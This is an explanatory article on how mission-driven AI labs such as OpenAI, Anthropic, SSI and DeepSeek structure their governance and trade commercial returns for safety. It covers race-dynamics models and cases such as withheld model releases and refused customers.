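# AI labs that put a mission ahead of commercial returns: the strategy and its governance

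## What a mission-driven lab is and what it can give up

A mission-driven lab is an AI developer whose stated primary goal is a public outcome rather than profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would benefit all of humanity. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Its charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Several smaller labs have similar aims.

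These labs face a conflict between their mission and their need for money. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, take billions of dollars to build, and investors usually expect a return and a say in how the lab is run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing that the company had raised $141 billion and made roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Customers matter as much as investors, because a lab that turns customers away must replace that revenue with money from investors or make do with less computing power.

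Takeovers, or the threat of them, can push a company into a harmful business it had avoided, a process the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift." Suppose a company earns less than it could because it stays out of a harmful business. A bidder who would enter that business can offer more than the current share price. Each small shareholder knows that their own sale is unlikely to decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the harm sell. Directors anticipate this and enter the business themselves to keep the bidder away. Hart and Zingales's remedies all shift power from ordinary shareholders to the board or to one dominant owner.

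That may be too narrow a remedy for an AI lab. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, traces much of the pressure for profit to staff who hold shares as part of their pay and to the big technology companies that both supply a lab and own a stake in it. The threat of a takeover hardly applies to a company whose voting majority is not for sale, but staff and suppliers can still put pressure on it without a vote. Engineers can leave, and a supplier can hold back chips or cash.

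### Boards, votes and shares

A company's board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect the directors and can remove them. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which require them to inform themselves before they decide and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. Shareholders can sue directors who breach these duties. Many companies also pay directors in shares, as Anthropic points out in explaining why it departed from the standard model, so directors gain when the share price rises.

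Courts seldom second-guess a decision that an informed board made in good faith, so a board that delays a risky product can usually defend the delay as good for the company in the long run.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. It can sell shares and pay dividends like any other company, but its directors may accept a lower profit for the sake of the stated benefit without having to argue that the sacrifice will eventually pay off. PBC status permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them answer to the public, as Anthropic concedes about its own legal form.

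A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may charge for its services and run a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus to the people who control it, a rule called the nondistribution constraint. Its directors often choose their own successors. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities. A nonprofit can also own shares in a company or appoint the company's board.

A share normally carries both control rights and cash-flow rights. Control rights are the power to elect and remove directors or to decide company matters by vote. Cash-flow rights are the right to a portion of the company's profits or sale value. A hypothetical company shows how far lawyers can separate the two.

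A hypothetical lab called Redwing has 100 million shares. Its founder owns 10 million, with ten votes each, and investors own the other 90 million, with one vote each. The founder has 100 million of the 190 million votes, about 53%. That makes the founder the controlling shareholder, meaning one with enough votes to elect the board however the others vote. But if a buyer paid $10 billion for Redwing, the founder would get only $1 billion and the investors would get $9 billion.

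Suppose Redwing now issues one more share and gives it to a panel of outside scientists. The share pays nothing but carries the right to elect three of the five directors, so the scientists choose most of the board without owning any of the company's value. The founder elects the other two directors and still wins every other vote.

Anthropic uses both devices. According to the cover page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and another lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, elect most of the directors. Neither share has economic rights.

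Separating voting power from financial stakes doesn't show that a company has a mission. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes a count by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders keep control for many reasons, and the share structure determines whose intentions count, whether those intentions are good or bad.

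### What a lab can forgo

Commercial restraint means deliberately giving up revenue, customers, capital, speed or returns for the sake of the mission. Cases can be grouped by what the lab gives up, and who bears the loss varies.

A lab can delay a release. Anthropic finished training a first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, months after ChatGPT came out. A lab can also refuse certain customers or uses. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by firms based in China, wherever those companies operated. In both cases the lab loses sales, and a late release may also lose it users who get used to a rival's product.

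Some labs forgo products altogether, at least for a time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which intends to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. Its founding announcement promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", as quoted in Stocktwits' *Nvidia, Alphabet Reportedly Back Ex-OpenAI Exec Ilya Sutskever’s AI Startup*.

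A lab can also decline outside capital, which keeps it independent but gives up speed. Liang Wenfeng, the hedge fund billionaire behind the Chinese lab DeepSeek, turned investors away for years and funded the work himself until mid-2026 (Lazarus, 2026, *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*).

When a lab limits investor returns, the investors bear the loss. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The cap no longer exists. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every shareholder now owns ordinary stock that rises with the company's value.

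Last, a lab can give up competing to build artificial general intelligence first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Keeping this promise would mean giving up more than any other restraint requires, but OpenAI has never declared that the conditions for it have been met.

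The definition requires a choice, so it excludes some cases that look similar. In mid-2026, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to selected partners, some weeks after Anthropic had faced limits on access to two of its own models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes both restrictions to the US government, which wanted time to assess the models and worried about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Because the labs were complying with the government, these cases don't show whether either would have restricted access on its own.

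### The labs in late 2026

The four companies below combine votes, money and products in quite different ways. The chipmaker NVIDIA names SSI's main backers in a joint announcement, and the Israeli business site CTech describes SSI as a company of a few dozen people with no product and no published research. The shareholding figure for DeepSeek comes from company registration records analysed in *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), by the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家). The list of DeepSeek's backers comes from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

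| Lab | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who funds it | Sells products? | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under nonprofit control | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director | Microsoft, other investors, customers | Yes | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | PBC with shares on Nasdaq | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders' share decides the rest | Public shareholders, Amazon, Google, customers | Yes | Anthropic; Lichtenberg |
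| Safe Superintelligence | Private corporation | Unclear | Venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia | None by August 2026 | NVIDIA; CTech |
| DeepSeek | Private limited company | Liang, with about 67% of the shares | Liang, Tencent, the battery maker CATL, state-backed investors, customers | Yes | IT之家; The Information |

OpenAI is the clearest real case of control without majority ownership. When it reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, yet the Foundation appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time. At DeepSeek, by contrast, Liang has the votes and also owns most of the value. Its newest outside investors hold their stakes through a partnership that he controls, so they share in the gains but he makes the decisions, including what the lab's mission is. He told investors before the first outside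 round that basic research came ahead of short-term profit, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

Two well-known nonprofit labs, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and EleutherAI, have no investors expecting a return. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up Ai2 in 2014. EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers and formed a nonprofit institute in 2023. Both publish models and research openly, and both have relied on donations and grants, which total a tiny fraction of what the companies in the table can spend.

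### Costly restraint and profitable caution

Caution is often profitable, even for a lab without a mission. A lab that tests its models carefully may avoid lawsuits, win contracts from banks and hospitals, and attract researchers who would not work for a careless employer. One can judge whether a mission made the difference by comparing the lab's choice with the most profitable option it had, given what its leaders knew at the time. The lab gave something up if it expected its choice to leave it with less money, fewer customers or a weaker position.

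Suppose Redwing delays a model by three months and loses $300 million in sales. The delay removes a one-in-five chance of a $1 billion legal bill, which is worth $200 million on average, and wins over some nervous banks whose contracts bring in $150 million. Redwing comes out $50 million ahead, and any sensible board would approve. Without the bank contracts, the delay costs $100 million on balance, so the board has to justify it by the mission, and it starts to matter who elected the directors.

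By this standard, much of a lab's good conduct is weak evidence about its governance. Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions, and that it designed its trust with rare, extreme events in mind. If so, a lab could behave carefully for years without its governance being tested.

Labs' statements about their own motives don't help much either, because they vary with the audience. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is roughly what one would expect in a document for investors, and one would expect the opposite in a recruiting talk for idealistic researchers. What a lab gave up, and whether it kept giving it up as the sacrifice grew, is better evidence.

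SSI is hard to classify because, so far, it may have postponed revenue rather than given it up. It has forgone product revenue, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that it had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and predicts a first product soon. Investors often back young companies that earn nothing in the hope of a large payoff later.

DeepSeek's refusal of outside money looks more like real restraint, partly because of how it ended. The Information reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted it to raise $7.4 billion. If that account is right, Liang accepted outside money at about the point where refusing it had begun to make the lab fall behind its competitors, though he kept voting control.

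Some costs are harder to see because they would show up in the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit against humanity's benefit could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. The record listing and the first-day jump don't settle whether it did. The jump only compares the market price with the price at which the company sold its shares, and nobody can observe what investors would have paid for the same company without the duty.

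## The case for trading market share for the mission

A lab that gives up sales or speed for its mission is making a bet. It expects the extra care to improve the outcome by more than its weaker position harms it. The bet rests on four premises:

1. One lab's system will do more than any other to decide how advanced AI turns out.
2. How carefully that lab works affects the odds of a good outcome.
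3. Extra care costs time, money or customers, which lowers the lab's chance of building the decisive system.
4. The gain in safety, including any that rivals copy, outweighs the harm from leaving more of the field to labs that may be less careful.

People who accept the first three can still disagree about the last, because it depends on how large the gain and the harm are.

### The formula

Let s be the chance that the lab's system is the decisive one. Let g be the chance of a good outcome if it is, and h the chance of a good outcome if a rival's system is decisive instead. The overall chance of success is

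P = s·g + (1 − s)·h

s is different from market share, though the two are linked. Customers bring in the revenue that buys chips and staff, so a lab that loses customers will usually see s fall too. But they don't have to move together, and SSI has staked its whole plan on having a decent s with no customers.

Suppose restraint lowers s by d, to s′, while g changes by Δg and h by Δh. Then P changes by

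s′·Δg + (1 − s′)·Δh − d·(g − h)

The first term is the benefit of the lab's own extra care. It is weighted by s′, the lab's reduced chance of building the decisive system, because the care only matters if the lab still builds that system. The middle term is the effect on rivals, which is positive if they copy the safer practice and negative if they respond by taking less care. The last term is the loss from giving up share, since every point of s that passes to a rival replaces a g chance of a good outcome with an h chance.

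Redwing, the hypothetical lab, can serve as an illustration. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | s | g | h | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restraint | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.660 |
| Restraint, small loss of share | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| Restraint, large loss of share | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.642 |
| Large loss of share, but rivals copy | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.6675 |

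With the small loss, extra care adds 0.24 × 0.08, or about 0.019, and the lost share subtracts 0.06 × 0.20, or 0.012, so Redwing's mission comes out slightly ahead. With the large loss, extra care adds only 0.012 and the lost share subtracts 0.030. If rivals then improve by three points, that adds 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.026, which makes the sacrifice worthwhile again. When a lab has a small chance of winning, improvement among its rivals matters far more than its own. At an s of 0.15, a one-point improvement among rivals adds nearly six times as much as one at Redwing.

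If rivals don't change, Redwing can lose a fraction of its chance, s, equal to Δg divided by the gap between its new g and h without hurting the mission. Here that fraction is 0.08/0.28, or about 29%, so s can fall to roughly 0.21.

An awkward consequence is that the safer a lab is than its rivals, the more the mission suffers when it loses share. If h is lowered to 0.40, which makes Redwing's rivals much more dangerous, the loss of share Redwing can accept drops from 29% to 17%. The fall to 0.24, which raised P in the table, now lowers it from 0.52 to about 0.515. If the rivals were as safe as Redwing, it could drop out of the race without harming the mission. So the lab that the public should most want to win can give up the least share, and a lab that overrates its own safety will reach the same conclusion about itself.

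The formula also assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. If any lab's system could cause one, the probabilities multiply. With one rival, P would be 0.80 × 0.60, or 0.48, and raising g to 0.88 would increase it to about 0.53, regardless of Redwing's share. Restraint looks better in this case because losing share doesn't lower P, though P can never exceed the rival's 0.60.

### What happens when labs react to each other

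The example treats g and h as fixed numbers, but in a race each lab's caution depends on what it expects the others to do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a simple version in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

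The teams also have a level of "enmity", e, towards each other. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety level a little becomes slightly more likely to win, but it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(e·n), where μ is the range of capability, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose total safety. More teams or more enmity lowers the safety level. A wider range of capability raises it, because skimping on safety then seldom changes who wins.

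Here is the chance of disaster that their formulas give with full enmity and μ set to 2:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities usually increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a close second also takes risks. But full information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and the range of capability is narrow. Adding teams also usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough, because a weak, reckless team is then unlikely to win.

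The case with full information bears most directly on the argument for restraint. In that case, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. A careful lab therefore has a reason to get ahead, since a larger lead allows more caution. Reducing enmity is another way to increase safety, because halving it doubles the leader's safety level for a given lead. Armstrong and colleagues favoured building trust and encouraging teams to merge.

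In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) presented a later model that includes money. Each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety. When only the winner can cause a disaster, their equation for overall safety has the same form as the formula for P, extended to any number of labs. They solved the model by computer for many sets of assumptions, so their results are patterns that held across those runs, not proofs.

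They asked what happens when one lab gets cheaper chips. A large enough subsidy can reduce the risk of disaster to any desired level, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can concentrate on safety. Smaller subsidies are less reliable. If the favoured lab is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals, they often make the outcome less safe, partly because the rivals neglect safety to keep up.

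Restraint is a little like a subsidy in reverse, so a modest retreat by a careful lab might let its rivals relax and raise h. This is an inference, and it applies imperfectly to a lab with a mission, since every lab in the model wants to win and values safety only because a disaster would spoil the prize. Jensen and colleagues note that a lab that cared only about safety would behave differently.

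A lab that gives up its lead may also find it harder to stay cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also took account of their opponent's earlier choices. The finding may not apply to companies, but it casts doubt on the assumption in the Redwing example that g goes up as s goes down.

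### A collective action problem

Labs might all prefer a slower, safer race and still fail to get one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They used "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, which leaves labs free to compete on everything else.

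Responsible development costs a lab money and may lose it the advantage of being first. Other industries face similar trade-offs without a race to the bottom. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but regulation, liability and customers' expectations hold them to a minimum standard of safety. Askell and her co-authors thought these pressures were weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

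A small set of invented payoffs shows how the problem works. The numbers are what Redwing gets.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redwing is careful | 8 | 2 |
| Redwing races | 9 | 3 |

Redwing does better by racing, whatever the rival does. If the rival faces the same payoffs, both race and get 3, although both would get 8 if they were careful. Even if Redwing were certain that the rival would be careful, it would still race, to get 9 instead of 8. Now suppose a liability law cuts the payoff for racing against a careful rival from 9 to 7. Redwing should then be careful if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

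Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust that others will reciprocate. The other four correspond to the boxes in the table: a larger reward for mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a worse result when everyone races. A lab's own restraint helps mainly by building trust, because it gives rivals evidence of how the lab will behave. It does little to change the 9 in the table, so they also looked to oversight and industry standards.

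The analysis is deliberately pessimistic in assuming that companies seek only profit, and it could also overestimate the value of speed. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. If being first in AI brings little advantage, companies give up little by holding back, and the collective action problem mostly goes away.

### Stepping aside for a safer project

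In its Charter, OpenAI gives the most radical answer to the racing problem by promising to help a careful rival finish first. Keeping that promise would remove a competitor and give the leader more resources. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but described a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

The formula shows why this could make sense. If the other project is as safe as OpenAI, g − h is zero, so losing market share does not harm the mission and any help that makes the leader safer is pure gain. The Charter says explicitly that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped someone else succeed. In Armstrong's model, the promise reduces enmity towards any qualifying project to zero and the number of teams by one.

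But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and a lab racing its competitors has a strong incentive to conclude that they don't share its values or take safety seriously. The Charter also doesn't cover what to do if two or three rivals reach the threshold together. A nonprofit board with no stake in the company's sale value might find the Charter's promise easier to keep than investors would, which is one reason it matters who controls OpenAI.

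It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's April 2026 principles do not mention stepping aside and describe the company as a much larger force in the world than it used to be. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the clause intact.

### Staying at the frontier

The same Charter commits OpenAI to being at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Anthropic has made the fullest case for this view. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons why safety researchers need the most capable models:

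- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by judging its answers against written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods hold up as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

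Anthropic believes that researchers who want to study a model's inner workings or retrain it need to build such systems themselves rather than rent access to another company's model. The company conceded that this creates a difficult trade-off, because safety research could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, while too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

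The strength of this argument depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and Anthropic has described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods nearly suffice, so g and h are both high and it hardly matters who wins. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but effort can prevent it, so a careful lab at the frontier can do the most good. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Then g is close to zero too, a larger s doesn't help, and the lab's job is to gather the evidence and raise the alarm. Anthropic wrote that it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it has enough evidence to rule it out. A critic can fairly ask how that is consistent with building ever more capable models.

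Anthropic's other argument is about its rivals, and so about Δh. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques and match its practices to compete for staff. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

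Because the formula gives most of the weight to rivals, this could justify a large sacrifice. It could equally justify avoiding one, because Amodei says the effect is stronger for the leading company. If so, Δh depends on s′, and a lab that gives up too much share also loses some of its power to set an example. The fourth row of the Redwing table may therefore be too favorable, since it assumes Redwing keeps its full influence after losing half its chance of winning.

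Amodei's evidence comes from his own hiring experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Even if rivals copy safety practices, they may use part of the safety gain to go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that divide their computing power between customers, safety and capability research. The labs start with 5% on safety and 50% on capability research, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. When Gan raised the safety share to 25% at every lab, each lab responded by raising capability research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still fell, to about 54%. The starting figures are assumptions, so the direction of the response is more informative than its size.

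### The charge that both views license racing

Critics object that neither position restrains anyone. The Charter calls for OpenAI to compete at the cutting edge until a rival qualifies for help, and Anthropic's argument justifies keeping up with whatever the fastest lab does. Both positions depend on a lab's opinion of its competitors, which is usually biased in the lab's own favor.

Labs that misjudge each other can make a good outcome less likely, even when both act for the sake of the mission. Suppose two labs have equal chances of winning, and each would produce a good outcome with a probability of 0.80. Each wrongly believes the other's figure is 0.40, and so estimates P, the overall chance of a good outcome, at 0.60. Either could raise its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.65 by cutting safety until its own figure fell to 0.72. Each calculates that this would raise P to 0.608, so both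 cut safety. Their chances of winning stay equal, and the real chance of a good outcome falls from 0.80 to 0.72.

The formula also leaves out time. If Redwing's presence at the frontier makes every lab hurry, g and h both fall. A drop of 0.03 in each lowers P by 0.03, whatever the value of s. With a gap of 0.20 between g and h, Redwing would have to raise s from 0.30 to 0.45 to restore P to its earlier level. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly.

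*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing may not serve even a selfish competitor. Supporters of a race tend to assume a prisoner's dilemma, as in Redwing's original payoffs, where racing is the better move whatever the other side does. According to the paper, this model overstates the prize, understates the risks of speed, and treats the other side's choice as fixed, when racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

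Others think the labs are arguing about the wrong variable. Eli Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so no amount of care by one company or country is likely to be enough. In the formula's terms, he thinks g is much lower than Anthropic supposes, and only giving everyone more time can raise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will go well if companies do their jobs.

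Amodei's defence has changed with the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and AI's growing role in building its successors has sped up progress, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still rejects a full stop, mainly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. Both sides now want more time, which narrows their disagreement to how much is needed and whether a lab can responsibly keep building until governments agree to provide it.

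### Rivals, revenue and marketing

The most common objection to restraint is that if one lab slows down, its customers and engineers will go to its rivals, and the dangerous system will arrive at nearly the same time.

Gan's results partly support this. In his scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

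Rivals can even speed up when one lab holds back. Its restraint improves their odds of winning, and their response depends on how much of their payoff comes from winning. For three labs, Gan finds that rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint if the winner's prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less.

Restraint can work better when everyone can see the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that constantly observe each other and can change speed at any time. The risk of disaster starts once the more advanced firm's capabilities pass a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety or its rival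 catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either behavior can be an equilibrium. One lab's visible restraint probably has the best chance of changing the outcome in this middle range, because so much depends on what each firm expects of the other.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Visibility helps because firms can answer a rival's acceleration with their own. Armstrong finds that information is dangerous, but the teams in his model choose once and can't react, so knowing about a close rival only tempts them to take risks.

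A short delay may not let rivals gain much ground. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's scenario, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. At that rate, if one of three evenly matched labs delayed by six weeks, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to about 31%. Given Redwing's gap between g and h, the delay would make up for that loss if it raised g by about one and a half percentage points. This is only a rough guide, because Gan's prize is commercial leadership and the race to a decisive system could be far more sensitive to timing.

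Another objection is that revenue pays for safety research, so a lab that turns down revenue weakens its own mission. This has some merit, especially if safety research needs models that cost billions of dollars. But most of each extra dollar may go toward making models more capable. Suppose Redwing spends $10 billion a year on computing power and puts 5% of it, or $500 million, into safety. If it cut that budget by a tenth and doubled the safety share to 10%, it would spend $900 million on safety.

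Growth can also make safety harder. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a lab that expands its whole budget becomes safer only if the extra safety work outweighs the added difficulty of making a better-performing system safe. Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power. A lab that quadruples its spending on each then doubles its performance. If every doubling of performance cuts the safety that a given effort produces to a quarter, the odds of a safe outcome halve despite the extra work. If each doubling cuts it by only 30%, those odds rise by about 40%. The revenue argument depends on which case is closer to the truth for frontier models, which nobody knows.

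Finally, restraint may be marketing. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture (using rules to keep competitors out) because of its warnings. Quartz wrote that one of his essays on AI risk also read as "a positioning statement."

A lab can answer that its motive makes no difference to P. More thorough testing that makes a model safer does so even if the company also wants to impress banks. The race to the top depends on caution bringing commercial benefits, because rivals will copy a practice that wins them staff and customers much sooner than one that only costs them money. The problem arises when a lab can get the reputation without doing the work. Buyers can seldom tell the difference, as Askell and her co-authors pointed out, so an empty promise could raise a lab's s without changing g, and rivals who copied the promise would not change h either.

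Outside inspection makes such bluffing harder. Amodei has proposed that every frontier company give independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic has begun to do this. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also committed to safety audits by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from getting ahead.

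## What labs have given up and what it cost

Labs have withheld models, turned away customers and slowed their own research. Most estimates of the cost come from the labs themselves, which want their sacrifices to look large to the public and manageable to investors.

### Two models held back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of passable prose, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) straight away and larger ones in May and August. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

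OpenAI had no products to sell in 2019, so delaying the release of the full GPT-2 model cost it little money. It lost some goodwill among researchers, several of whom called the decision a publicity stunt. Others soon matched the model anyway. In August two recent computer science graduates published a copy of the full version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and in September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model.

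Withholding models later became a way to make money. In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access to it, which gave the company its first commercial product. OpenAI argued that this would also let it cut off people who misused the model, and that was a real safety benefit.

Anthropic probably gave up more when it held back the first Claude in 2022 to avoid speeding up the field. In its *Core views*, the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it began deploying Claude once the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users within about two months. Microsoft and Google rushed out their own chatbots in early 2023.

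Nobody knows how much Claude would have earned if Anthropic had released it before ChatGPT. An earlier launch might have made Anthropic the household name, or demand might have overwhelmed a small company. The benefit of waiting was a delay of at most a few months in the chatbot race, because OpenAI started it anyway, but ChatGPT's lead among consumers lasted for years. In terms of the formula for when restraint is worthwhile, Anthropic lost some of its chance of leading the field, and its rivals became no more careful.

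### Refusing customers and capital

In September 2025, Anthropic decided to stop selling to Chinese-owned companies. It said that Chinese law could force these customers to hand over data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance their own military or AI work. An executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and Amodei later put the figure at several hundred million. Anthropic's sales were then running at about $5 billion a year, so the loss was noticeable but bearable.

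OpenAI had already blocked users located in China the year before, but Anthropic's rule went further by also restricting companies elsewhere based on who owned them. The Chinese lab Zhipu offered to help Claude's former customers switch to its own models. The rule also had commercial advantages for Anthropic. It hindered distillation, the practice of training models on another model's answers, by Chinese competitors, and it suited the political mood in Washington. A purely profit-seeking company might have made the same choice, though perhaps not while paying customers were bringing in hundreds of millions.

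The nonprofit lab EleutherAI reportedly turned down $100 million because the offer required it to give up its nonprofit status. EleutherAI relies on donations and grants, and the money would have let it train far larger models. The deal would also have brought in people with a claim on the proceeds, which would have given the lab a reason to stop giving its models away. The refusal had no obvious commercial benefit. But EleutherAI's mission was open research, which it could pursue with small models, so it needed the money less than a lab that believes its mission requires it to stay at the frontier.

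### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it would not offer the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools. It offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

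That offer is the only cost with a firm figure, and the figure is too high because it values free use at list price, which is more than Anthropic spends to provide it. The sales Anthropic lost by keeping Mythos from everyone else are harder to judge. A lab short of computing power loses less by turning customers away, since it could not have served them all. Glasswing also gave some of the world's largest software buyers access to Anthropic's best model, and the announcement was very good advertising.

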